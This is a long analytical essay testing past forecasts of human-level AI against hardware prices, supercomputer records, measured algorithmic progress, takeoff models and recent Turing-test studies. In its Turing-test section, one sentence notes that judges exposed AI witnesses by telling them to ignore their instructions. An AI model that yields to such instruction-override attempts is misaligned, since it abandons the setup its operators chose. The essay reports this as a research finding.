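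Moravec's forecasts for supercomputers did well. In 1997 he expected the biggest machines of a decade later to exceed 10¹⁴, his estimate of the brain's computing power, and BlueGene/L reached that level two years early. After IBM doubled the machine's size, eWeek's *IBM Dominates Semiannual Top 500 Supercomputer List* described it as nearly three times as fast as an average human brain, which implies a similar estimate for the brain of about 10¹⁴.

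*Mind Children* had set a harder test, a $10 million machine with 10¹³ operations per second before 2010. Roadrunner cost $100 million, according to Oil IT Journal's *TOP500—Department of Energy's 'Roadrunner' breaks petaflop* (2008), so a tenth of it would have cost $10 million and performed about 10¹⁴ operations per second, ten times the book's figure. Moravec also wanted 100 million megabytes of memory, one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, and the full Roadrunner had 98 million.

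Legg expected 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by 2020, so by the public record he was about two years too early. The true gap may be smaller, because by many accounts China already had two machines of this speed when Frontier took first place on the TOP500 list. Neither had been submitted to the list, but insideHPC's *Frontier Named No. 1 Supercomputer on TOP500 List* (2022) reports that one had been running for more than a year.

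The date also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. On a test that allows less precise numbers for part of the work, Frontier performed 6.86 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2022), so a machine about a seventh as fast could have reached 10¹⁸ on that test. Precision makes a bigger difference on newer chips built for AI. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026), Lux, a US government machine that joined the list in November 2026, performs 3.17 × 10¹⁷ operations per second at 64 bits and up to 4 × 10¹⁹ at 4 bits, so its speed ranges from about a third of Legg's level to as much as forty times that level, depending on the precision.

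The speed of the world's fastest supercomputer is growing more slowly than it used to. The record doubled about once a year between Roadrunner and the K computer. It took four years to double from Frontier to China's LineShine, which leads the list in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) with 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

But the biggest machines are no longer on the Top500 list. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the two largest AI data centres together have the computing power of 2.1 million H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2022. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits, so each site averages about 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith had put less than a 10% chance on the brain needing more than that.

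### Instructions, calculations and FLOP

The forecasters used different units. Moravec's MIPS measure instructions, which may add two numbers, fetch one from memory or decide which step comes next. FLOP/s measure only arithmetic on decimal numbers. A single instruction on a graphics card can make dozens of units do the same calculation at once, so the card carries out far fewer instructions per second than its FLOP/s rating. Kurzweil's "calculations per second" is an even looser measure, though Grace took it to be roughly the same as FLOP/s.

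To compare Moravec's figure with her prices, Grace used a relationship that Sandberg and Bostrom had found across real computers:

millions of FLOP/s = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89

The formula Sandberg and Bostrom published in 2008 converts Moravec's 100 million MIPS to 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, about a third of the figure one gets by treating an instruction as a FLOP. AI researchers had not yet widely adopted graphics cards, so the formula may not apply to that hardware. At the rates of improvement seen since, the choice of conversion shifts the date when brain-scale hardware became affordable by a few years in either direction.

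### What $1,000 buys

Consumer graphics cards are the cheapest widely sold hardware for this kind of arithmetic. The table's specifications come from Nvidia's account of its 2018 cards and its 2025 document on its newest series. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 30-Series Ampere Architecture Deep Dive* gives a launch price of $699 for the RTX 3080, and The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX "Blackwell" GPUs* gives $999 and $1,999 for the two 2025 cards. The other three prices are Nvidia's list prices. The second price column adjusts for US consumer inflation up to January 2025. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second.

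| Card | Launch price | In 2025 dollars | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1080 Ti, 2017 | $699 | $910 | 11.3 | None listed | None listed | None listed |
| RTX 2080 Ti, 2018 | $1,199 | $1,510 | 14.2 | 114 | 228 | 455 |
| RTX 3080, 2020 | $699 | $850 | 29.8 | 119 | 238 | None listed |
| RTX 4090, 2022 | $1,599 | $1,700 | 82.6 | 330 | 661 | None listed |
| RTX 5080, 2025 | $999 | $999 | 56.3 | 225 | 450 | 900 (1,801 with sparsity) |
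| RTX 5090, 2025 | $1,999 | $1,999 | 104.8 | 419 | 838 | 1,676 (3,352 with sparsity) |

Sparsity is a feature that lets the chip skip zeros in a neural network. The higher figures include the skipped calculations as if the chip had done them, and they apply only to networks that developers have pruned into the right pattern. All other figures in the table exclude sparsity.

These are all peak speeds, which real programs seldom reach. The 34.1 listed for the RTX 3080 at 32 bits in Nvidia's 2025 document also looks like a misprint, since the card's core count and clock speed give 29.8, in line with the "nearly 30" in Hexus' *GA102 as GeForce RTX 3080*.

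The first of these cards to reach Moravec's 10¹⁴ at 16 bits for under $1,000 was the RTX 3080, in 2020, provided it also keeps its running totals at 16 bits. Developers often prefer to keep the totals at 32 bits because rounding errors build up. That halves the speed and moves the date to 2025, with the RTX 5080. At 32 bits throughout, no card in the table reaches 10¹⁴ for under $1,000, and the RTX 5080 reaches a little over half of it.

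It is reasonable to adjust Moravec's price for inflation, since he was writing in 1997 and $1,000 then was worth about $1,970 in early 2025. The RTX 5090 costs almost exactly that and performs 1.05 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 32 bits. With Grace's conversion to 3 × 10¹³, the RTX 3080 was enough in 2020 even at 32 bits. Moravec had said "before 2030", so he was right about arithmetic speed on any of these readings. The lower estimate in *Mind Children*, 10¹³ operations per second for $1,000 by 2030, came true at least thirteen years early.

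He was wrong about memory. The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes, about a six-thousandth of what he called for. Memory has improved far more slowly than speed. Between the GTX 1080 Ti and the RTX 5080, 32-bit speed per dollar rose about 4.5 times after inflation, while memory per dollar rose by about a third. A buyer can add cheaper memory outside the card, but the card takes much longer to access it. The $1,000 here also doesn't cover the computer that a graphics card needs.

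By 2025, $1,000 still didn't buy Kurzweil's original level of 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which he had expected by about 2020. In 2020, the RTX 3080 provided about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ per $1,000 at 16 bits, about a sixtieth of that level. Even the RTX 5080's highest figure, at 4 bits with sparsity, is less than a fifth of 10¹⁶, and allowing for inflation since his 2005 book doesn't close the gap. At 16 bits, the shortfall in 2025 was a factor of 44, or five and a half doublings. At Epoch AI's rate of one doubling every 2.6 years, closing it would take until about 2039. Kurzweil's 2024 book preferred a level of 10¹⁴, which had already been available for $1,000 for four years.

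Grace preferred a threshold of $1 million, which gives very different dates. The last two columns below are in 2025 dollars and include only the price of the cards.

| Operations per second | Fastest machine on the TOP500 | $1 million of cards | One card under $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 2005 | By 2017, at 32 bits | 2020 at 16 bits, not yet at 32 bits |
| 10¹⁵ | 2008 | By 2017, at 32 bits | 2025, only at 4 bits with sparsity |
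| 10¹⁶ | 2011 | By 2017, at 32 bits | Not yet |
| 10¹⁸ | 2022 | 2025, only at 4 bits with sparsity | Not yet |

If the rest of the machine doubled the cost, $1 million would have bought 10¹⁶ FLOPS in 2018, and only at 16-bit precision. Sandberg and Bostrom had predicted that $1 million would buy 10¹⁸ FLOPS in 2019 if supercomputer prices kept falling at their old rate, or in 2042 with ordinary commercial hardware. The 2019 date was too early, since even in 2025 $1 million of RTX 5080s provided only about a quarter of 10¹⁸ FLOPS at 16-bit precision. If performance per dollar doubled every 2.6 years, $1 million would buy the full 10¹⁸ in about 2031.

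The 16-bit column is probably the best single guide, because developers have trained most large networks at that precision. It gives 2020 for 10¹⁴ at $1,000 and no date yet for anything higher. Nobody knows how precisely a brain computes, but a signal crossing a synapse is surely not accurate to seven decimal digits, which is roughly what 32 bits provide. Four bits can represent only sixteen different values, though developers do run finished networks at 4 bits, usually with some loss of quality.

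### Prices since 2015

AI Impacts had tried to answer the question earlier, using the prices available. In April 2015, Grace used a price of about $10⁻¹³ per hour for each FLOP/s of hardware. At that price, enough hardware to match the brain cost about $3 an hour by Moravec's estimate and about $1,000 an hour by Kurzweil's. By Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, simulating the brain's spiking neurons cost $100,000 an hour, and simulating its metabolism as well cost a trillion dollars an hour. If Moravec was right and software hardly mattered, Grace wrote, "we would already be in the robot revolution".

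Grace also checked Moravec's price chart against her own data and found that it had held up. The chart implied a price of about $1 for a billion FLOP/s in 2015, and she had found $3. But Moravec had become less confident by 2009. He thought prices had been falling more slowly since 1990, and he allowed another 20 or 30 years to close the gap, which would be 2029 to 2039.

In December 2017, AI Impacts estimated a 30% chance that the hardware date had passed, using a threshold of between 4 billion and 130 billion FLOP/s per dollar. The RTX 3080 passed the top of that range in 2020, with 170 billion at 16 bits, but at 32 bits even the RTX 5080 is still within it, at 56 billion. The brain figures behind the range come from a communication benchmark, which measures how fast a computer can follow links through a large network. Extra arithmetic units do little to speed that up, so comparing a card's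 FLOP/s rating with the threshold may overstate its performance.

In 2015 Grace expected prices to fall tenfold every four years. By 2017 AI Impacts put the recent rate at tenfold every 10 to 16 years, but kept the four-year figure for the longer historical record. The cards support the slower rate. From 2017 to 2025, their 32-bit speed per dollar doubled about every 3.6 years after inflation, equivalent to a tenfold rise in twelve years. That is slower than Epoch AI's doubling time of 2.6 years, although comparing two cards is a rough way to measure a trend.

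Price-performance has improved even more slowly of late. At 32-bit precision, the RTX 5090 is 27% faster than the RTX 4090, which was 132% faster than its own predecessor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive*. The RTX 5090 also costs 25% more, so 32-bit performance per dollar barely improved, without adjusting for inflation.

Most of the recent improvement has come from using fewer bits. From the GTX 1080 Ti at 32 bits to the RTX 5080 at 4 bits, without sparsity, speed per dollar rose 73-fold in eight years. It doubled every 15 months, faster than the 18 months that many forecasters assumed. The old trend has therefore survived if 4-bit arithmetic is good enough for a mind, although growth at 32 bits has slowed badly. Precision can't keep falling, because only two halvings are left from 4 bits.

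Hardware has also become harder to buy. ITPro describes a shortage of memory and other components in 2026, as the companies that run the largest data centres outbid everyone else. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that only 27 new machines joined the TOP500 in November, the fewest in its history, and that the combined speed of all 500 had grown 4.4% in six months. Over the same period, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew 2.5-fold a year. The total supply is therefore growing quickly, but a person with $1,000 may get less than launch prices suggest. Higher prices could in principle even push a hardware date later. The date for 10¹⁴ at 16 bits looks safe, since prices would have to more than double before $1,000 stopped buying that much.

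The highest price threshold so far comes from a 2017 post on the blog Bayesian Investor. The post starts from Grace's hourly costs and guesses that large organisations would pay between $100,000 and $1 million an hour for human-level AI. It assumes a brain of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and a budget of $500,000 an hour, and concludes that the hardware would become affordable "approximately now". Moravec's threshold was a $1,000 computer, which costs about four cents an hour if it runs for three years, so the post's threshold was more than ten million times as high. The two hardware dates are within a decade or so of each other only because the post's estimate of the brain's computing was also 100,000 times Moravec's.

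### A lifetime of training

These dates are for running a brain-scale system. The comparable figure for training one is the unadjusted lifetime anchor. It is 10²⁴ FLOP if the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and it changes in proportion to that estimate.

| Brain estimate | Computation in a lifetime | A training run that exceeded it |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 10²³ FLOP | GPT-3, 2020 |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10²⁴ FLOP | PaLM, 2022 |
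| 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP | GPT-4, 2023 |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 10²⁷ FLOP | Grok 4 reached about half of it in 2025 |

OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-4, but Epoch AI estimates it at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or twenty lifetimes. Its estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or five hundred lifetimes, among the largest published estimates. Most developers no longer publish these figures, so there may well have been larger training runs since.

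None of these models was human-level on release. OpenAI described GPT-4 as less capable than people in many real-world situations. If human-level AI required only a lifetime's worth of brain computation, and the brain performs 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, GPT-4's training computation should have been enough. Its shortfall rules out the simplest version of the view that software arrives with the hardware, at least for the training methods developers were using. This evidence is less decisive if the brain performs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

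It is much weaker evidence about why the models fell short. A child starts with what evolution put into the genome, learns through a body as well as from words, and may have a better learning method. Any one of these could explain the gap. The models' shortfall also doesn't show that more computation would fail, since Cotra's adjusted median for this anchor was 10²⁸ FLOP, twenty times Grok 4's total.

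Bayesian Investor had made a similar adjustment in a different way. He thought developers would have to raise an AI much as parents raise a child, and he guessed that reaching the level of a five-year-old would take one to three years of brain-scale computing. They would have to repeat this tens to thousands of times to find a design that developed well. If the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a thousand three-year attempts would take about 10²⁶ FLOP, which Grok 4 exceeded in a single run. At the 10¹⁹ FLOP/s he actually used, they would take about 10³⁰ FLOP. However, his estimate was mainly about trying many different designs, which one long run of a single design doesn't do.

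The two largest data centres each have about the computing power of a million H100s. Either could now perform Cotra's 10²⁸ operations in nine or ten months if its chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, but a developer would have to commit the entire site to one model for that long.

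## Measured algorithmic progress, 2023 to 2026

Cotra's training requirement of 10²⁸ FLOP assumes the methods of 2020. If better methods have since cut the computation needed by a factor of a hundred, a training run that would have taken a data centre nine or ten months would now take about three days. This reduction matters to her forecast as much as the chips do, and in 2020 she had to estimate it mainly from image classifiers. Researchers have since measured it for language models, and most find much faster progress than she assumed. Their central estimates of how much the required computation falls each year range from a factor of about 2 to a factor of 60, partly because they don't all measure the same thing.

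### How the measurements work

If the computation needed for a fixed result halves every h months, each year it falls by:

yearly factor = 2^(12/h)

A halving time of 8 months means an improvement by a factor of 2.8 a year, compared with 1.7 for the image classifiers and the 1.3 to 1.4 that Cotra usually assumed.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They compared how well each model predicted the next word of a standard text, and fitted an equation of this form:

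error = (A / N^α) × e^(−at) + (B / D^β) × e^(−bt)

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, t is the number of years since a base year, and the other letters are constants that the fit has to find. The error shrinks as developers use bigger models and more text. The exponentials describe how much it also shrinks each year at a fixed size, which the researchers attribute to better algorithms and data. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the two yearly rates combine into one halving time, in months:

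h = 12 × ln 2 / (a/α + b/β)

The estimated doubling time for algorithmic efficiency was 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3). That is a gain of 2.7 times a year (1.8 to 6.3), which people usually round to 3.

Developers increased computation and improved algorithms at the same time, so it is hard to separate the two effects with a fit like this. The fit also assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a researcher on the 2024 paper concedes that this could have made growth look as much as nine times too fast. He also gives a wider interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year, based on updated data.

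Predicting the next word is a narrow test, and most benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is what a developer gains from computation alone, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimates of k come from three families of Llama, Meta's language models, because Meta trained the models within each family by the same recipe at different sizes. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

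The estimate of k comes from only twelve models. The two older Llama families imply a factor of 4 or 5 a year, and the newest implies 20. The intervals together run from 1 to 50. Using the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones gives a central figure of about 9.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), gives the fastest estimates. Its analyst used a simpler method. He chose a series of performance levels on an index of ten benchmarks. For each level, he found the models that successively reached it with less training compute than any before, and drew a line through them. The median estimate was 16× per year, and the weighted average was about 60×. Estimates from individual lines range from 2× to about 30,000× per year.

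He checked the result against two models in the Qwen series. The newer one came out seven and a half months later and performed better with about a tenth of the computation, which is equivalent to the computation needed for the same performance falling by a factor of at least 40 a year. But a method that selects the model that used the least computation at each level of performance also tends to select models whose computation has been underestimated.

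| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | None given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Next-word prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
| The *Rosetta Stone* paper | Most capable models | 6 | 1–50 |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16 or 60 | 2–200 around an overall guess of 20 |
| Epoch AI's newsletter | Overall guess, all training included | 10 | 2–50 |

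### Why the estimates differ

MIRI's figures measure how quickly the computation needed to repeat an existing achievement falls. Cotra's forecast depends on the rate of progress at the frontier, where developers are trying to do something for the first time. Repeating an achievement is easier because developers can train a small model on the answers of a large one. DistilBERT, an early model trained this way, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute. Developers can't use this method to reach a capability that no model yet has.

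The first model to reach a level may also have used more computation than it needed. In MIRI's data, Grok 3 was the first to reach one of the levels, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less computation. Algorithms had not improved tenfold in that week. When a reader objected to such cases, the analyst removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama model. The median stayed at 16, but the weighted average fell from 57 to 44. The figures of 3 to 10 times a year are therefore better for forecasting the frontier than 16 or 60.

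The measured rate of progress also depends on how difficult the target is. Cotra expected narrow, well-measured tasks to exaggerate progress. Hernandez and Brown had warned that their 44-fold gain might instead greatly underestimate progress on image classification, because algorithms may improve fastest before anyone first reaches a capability. Alexander thinks later research has proved them right, because measured rates differ about tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

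Some of the computation saved in training has moved to running the models. Since late 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before answering, which takes more computation for every answer. According to Epoch AI, this improved the early reasoning models' scores on some benchmarks about as much as ten times more training compute would have. MIRI's analysis uses each model's score at its highest reasoning effort but doesn't account for the computation that effort requires. Hans Gundlach of MIT and his colleagues, whose work is cited in the full version of MIRI's post, looked at running costs instead. They found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, but only by a factor of about 3 after they adjusted for cheaper hardware and competition between companies.

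"Algorithmic progress" may also be a poor name for what these studies measure. If efficiency improved 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Epoch AI's writer doubts that the modest differences between their designs could explain that large a gain. He thinks much of it came from better training data, on which companies now spend billions of dollars, and much of the rest from a few inventions that work better in larger models.

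### Gains that grow with the size of the model

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the second explanation by training small models with and without the main inventions of the previous decade. Individually, most inventions saved less than half of the computation. Together, they made training 7.9 times more efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate gains. The 2024 fit had implied a gain of about 22,000-fold over roughly the same period.

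They found most of the missing gain in the change from LSTMs, the standard language networks before 2017, to transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. The transformer needed about 8 times less computation to reach an easy score and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with the size of the training run. Extended to the typical large run of 2023, about 10²² FLOP, the advantage becomes 352-fold. A better balance between model size and training data, which DeepMind worked out in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla, adds a factor of 3.7. Everything else adds 2.6:

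352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

That gain averages about 2.1 times a year from 2012 to 2023. For runs of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the same period was about 20-fold, or roughly 1.3 times a year, which happens to be the rate Cotra had assumed for much larger models.

These results rest on a very long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 352-fold figure assumes that a trend seen in tiny models continues for another five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and his colleagues also left out reasoning models and did no experiments on data. A University of Chicago team reached a similar conclusion by reviewing past advances in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. They found that researchers had needed a lot of computing to develop and test the biggest ones.

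If most gains depend on scale, Cotra's formula has a problem, because it treats algorithms and physical computation as separate terms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares two simple models, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

- Separate terms: capability = A × T
- Algorithms that need scale: capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A and T both start at 100, so capability is 10,000 in either model. If researchers raise A to 1,000 and T stays the same, capability rises tenfold in the first model and not at all in the second. Capability in the second model then rises only when developers can afford more computation. If T also reaches 1,000, the two models agree again.

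The second model is deliberately extreme. If spending slowed down, the benefits of better algorithms would soon stop growing too, whereas in Cotra's formula algorithms would keep improving at the same rate. Moravec also expected better software to follow from more computing power, but in the second model the software may already exist and need only a machine big enough to benefit from it.

Another possible reason for the pattern is that researchers expected to have more computation every year, so they concentrated on algorithms that suit large models. If computation stopped growing, they might look for other improvements and find them, but the evidence so far can't show how many.

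Measured progress also depends on the starting point. A series of ever larger transformers of one modern type becomes 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage when compared with ordinary transformers. Cotra measured her requirement with the methods of 2020, which already included the transformer, so the largest gain that Gundlach and his colleagues found can't reduce it. Their remaining factors, 3.7 and 2.6, multiply to just under 10. Even if all of that gain had come between 2020 and 2023, it would be about 2.1 times a year. Better data could have added more, but a forecaster who applies 3 times a year from 2020 onwards is assuming more than these experiments show.

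### When AI does some of the research

Cotra assumed that algorithms improve at a fixed rate, no matter who does the research. In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson published a model in which AI gradually takes over some of that research. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of the tasks in the economy, including research on chips and algorithms, and it attracts more investment. Both effects make effective compute grow faster, so the next system can do still more.

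In Davidson's central case, an AI that can do every task needs 10,000 times the effective compute of one that can do 20% of them. At the original model's growth rate of about 2.5 times a year, crossing that gap would take ten years. According to Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson expected it to take about three years, with greatly superhuman AI within another year. AI therefore shortens the software lag by helping to write the missing software. Alexander later estimated that this feedback had moved Cotra's median from 2053 to 2043.

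John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) checked the model against newer data. Crox gives its original date for full automation of the economy as about 2040, and he made two changes:

1. He raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5 to about 12 times a year, using Epoch AI's figures of 4 to 5 for physical computation and 3 for algorithms. By itself this moved the date to late 2034.
2. He lowered the effective compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. By itself this moved the date to 2032.

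Together they gave an estimate of late 2028. Crox then allowed for slower growth in computation and slower algorithmic progress from 2025. His scenarios ranged from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030.

The lower target moved the date further than the faster growth did, but Crox had much less evidence for the target. He judged that the best systems of 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and estimated their effective compute at about 10²⁷ FLOP. He then used Davidson's assumptions to estimate how much more effective compute a system would need to do all of them. He admitted that the 2.5% figure was hard to support with data.

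### Why Cotra's date was late

In February 2026, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander used Crox's comparison to explain why Cotra's median of about 2050 now looked twenty years too late. He argued that she had been nearly right about spending and chip prices but badly wrong about algorithms, which had improved by a factor of 3 a year, not the 1.3 she had assumed. Correcting that one number, he wrote, would have brought her forecast very close to current expectations.

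Alexander says Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year, compared with an actual 10.7. But her long-run rates for spending, prices and algorithms multiply to only about 2.4, close to the 2.5 that Crox gives for Davidson's original model. Alexander also uses 3.6 for the measured growth of physical computation, so he may have repeated that figure by mistake. The mistake overstates how much of the gap between forecast and outcome came from algorithms. Growth in algorithms was 2.3 times what Cotra had assumed, and growth in physical computation was about twice what her long-run rates imply. Part of the gap in physical computation comes from longer training runs, which she had left out. The rest may be smaller than it looks, because her full model also had spending rise faster before 2025.

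The simplified calculation with a gap of twelve orders of magnitude shows the effect of each correction. The last column keeps Cotra's 1,000-fold limit on the gain from algorithms.

| Rates used from 2020 | Yearly growth | Date without the limit | Date with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2.4 | 2052 | 2055 |
| Algorithms raised to 3 | 5.5 | 2036 | 2055 |
| Physical computation raised to 3.6 | 4.7 | 2038 | 2038 |
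| Both raised | 10.7 | 2032 | 2036 |

Alexander is right that the faster algorithmic rate alone brings the date forward by sixteen years if algorithmic progress has no limit. With the 1,000-fold limit, the faster rate doesn't change the date, because algorithms reach the limit in 2026 instead of 2046 and developers still have to wait until 2055 for enough physical computation. Alexander's correction therefore requires a higher limit as well as a higher rate. Faster growth in physical computation brings the date forward with or without the limit.

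Scale-dependence weakens Alexander's correction further. Algorithms improved by a factor of 3 a year while physical computation grew by a factor of 3.6. If algorithmic progress depends entirely on growth in physical computation, then under Cotra's slower physical growth of 1.82 times a year, algorithms would have improved by a factor of only about 1.7 a year. The date in the second row would then be about 2045 without the limit, halfway between her forecast and his correction.

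The uncertainty in the measurements is just as important. If physical growth continues at 3.6 times a year without limit, the *Rosetta Stone* paper's range for algorithmic progress gives dates from 2042, at 1 time a year, to 2025, at 50 times a year. Physical growth may not last, though. Crox thought it could continue only until around 2030, when each company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for the next generation of models.

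A critic on the forum LessWrong replied that the anchors themselves were wrong. The critic argued that averaging helps if several rough estimates are of the same quantity, but not if the method behind them is unrelated to how people will build AI, and gave the computation in nematodes as one example. Even if the errors in the high and low anchors cancel out, the critic argued, that doesn't make the middle one credible.

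The critic also thought that reasoning models were the kind of unforeseen change Yudkowsky had predicted. Alexander thought they were too small to matter across twelve orders of magnitude. He has the stronger case numerically, since a tenfold gain is one order of magnitude, or about a year of progress at the updated rates. But he grants that Yudkowsky's more general argument for expecting AI before 2050 was basically right.

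Crox's calculation partly supports the critic. Alexander says Crox got 2030 by putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, but those numbers alone gave late 2034. Getting 2030 also required a computation target 5,000 times smaller, so the amount of computation required still mattered a good deal.

Alexander's diagnosis explains why the model gave a late date, but it can't show that the model's compute target is right. The reruns calculate when developers could afford the equivalent of 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 methods, and nobody knows whether that would produce transformative AI. A date that agrees with current opinion is weak evidence for the target, because when effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, very different targets give similar dates. If algorithmic progress and spending are not capped, Cotra's short-horizon median of 10³¹ FLOP gives late 2027, and her long-horizon median of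 10³⁸ FLOP, ten million times higher, gives 2034.

Only the lifetime anchor has been tested so far. At the updated rates, the largest training runs passed its median of 10²⁸ FLOP around late 2024, but transformative AI did not follow.

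## How each lag stands in 2026

A software lag ends when human-level AI arrives, so measuring one requires deciding whether that has happened. The decision is harder because the forecasters had different tests in mind. Machines now pass the easiest of these tests, Turing's, but not the hardest.

### Passing for human

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), judges exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, then decided which was the person. In the main studies, 284 students and paid online participants played 1,023 games of up to five minutes. A later study used 15-minute games.

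Some models received only background information and an instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. The researchers included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges could spot a weak program.

| System | Length of game | Judges chose it over the person |
|---|---|---|
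| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% |

Turing forecast that judges would be right no more than 70% of the time. They were right 27% of the time against GPT-4.5 with its persona and 64% of the time without the persona. Both results met his forecast, about 25 years after the date he gave.

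In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) had GPT-5.2 write its own instructions instead of using the researchers' persona. They ran their test in Finnish, expecting the model to do worse because it would have seen less Finnish in training. Of 36 judges, 17 chose correctly, 16 wrongly, and 3 were undecided. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but participants judged and answered at the same time, and the average judge asked only five questions. With so few games, the judges' true accuracy could plausibly be as high as 64%.

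Both studies bear on Kapor's reason for betting against Kurzweil. He argued that a machine can't learn from text what it is like to have a body and a life. Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experiences were among the least effective at telling people from machines, perhaps because the models had read so many descriptions of those experiences. In the Finnish study, looking for signs of contact with the physical world didn't help either. Judges there did worst when they relied on language, often because they assumed that colloquial Finnish came from a person.

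Kapor's argument has some support, though. Segersven and Henttonen cite an earlier test among rock climbers in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. A judge who knows a subject from long experience may still have an advantage. Jones and Bergen's judges also did unusually well when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its instructions, though few did so.

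Machines have done less well in other formats. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges correctly classified 84% of spoken dialogues between a person and a machine. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues put 17 people and 19 language models into three-minute group chats, and participants sometimes mistook models for people. That study is too small to show much more.

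### The state of the Kapor bet

None of these tests would settle the bet, because the rules that KurzweilAI published require two-hour interviews. At the pace of the 15-minute games, each interview would have about 176 messages instead of 22.

The published pass rates would not guarantee a win even if they held up for two hours. If each judge independently had a 59% chance of mistaking the computer for a person, as in the games with GPT-5, the computer would fool at least two of three judges about 63% of the time. It would do so in three consecutive trials about 25% of the time. It would still have to meet the bet's second condition, which concerns how human the judges rank it.

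The bet still has no winner, though Kurzweil can call for a test session before 2029 if he provides or raises the money. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, gave an 85% chance that a computer would pass under the bet's rules in time for Kurzweil to win (question by Barnett, 2020, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*).

### Whether human-level AI has arrived

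A machine can pass for human without matching people across the range of intellectual work. Only 12% of Jones and Bergen's games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, and not knowing something was one of the better signs that a witness was human. Bergen concludes, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that the Turing test increasingly measures humanlikeness. Kurzweil had expected that a computer would need greater-than-human intelligence to pass, but such a computer would also have to hide that intelligence.

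ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of general ability. It puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, and the system has to work out the goal and how to reach it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with one that preserves OpenAI's record of the model's reasoning between requests. The lower score is fairer for comparing companies, but the higher one may better show what Astra can do with software that suits it.

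In an interview around 2011, Legg said he thought human-level AI would be getting close when a machine could learn a very wide range of games from raw input and transfer its understanding between them. ARC-AGI-3 tests a similar ability, but in environments built for the test.

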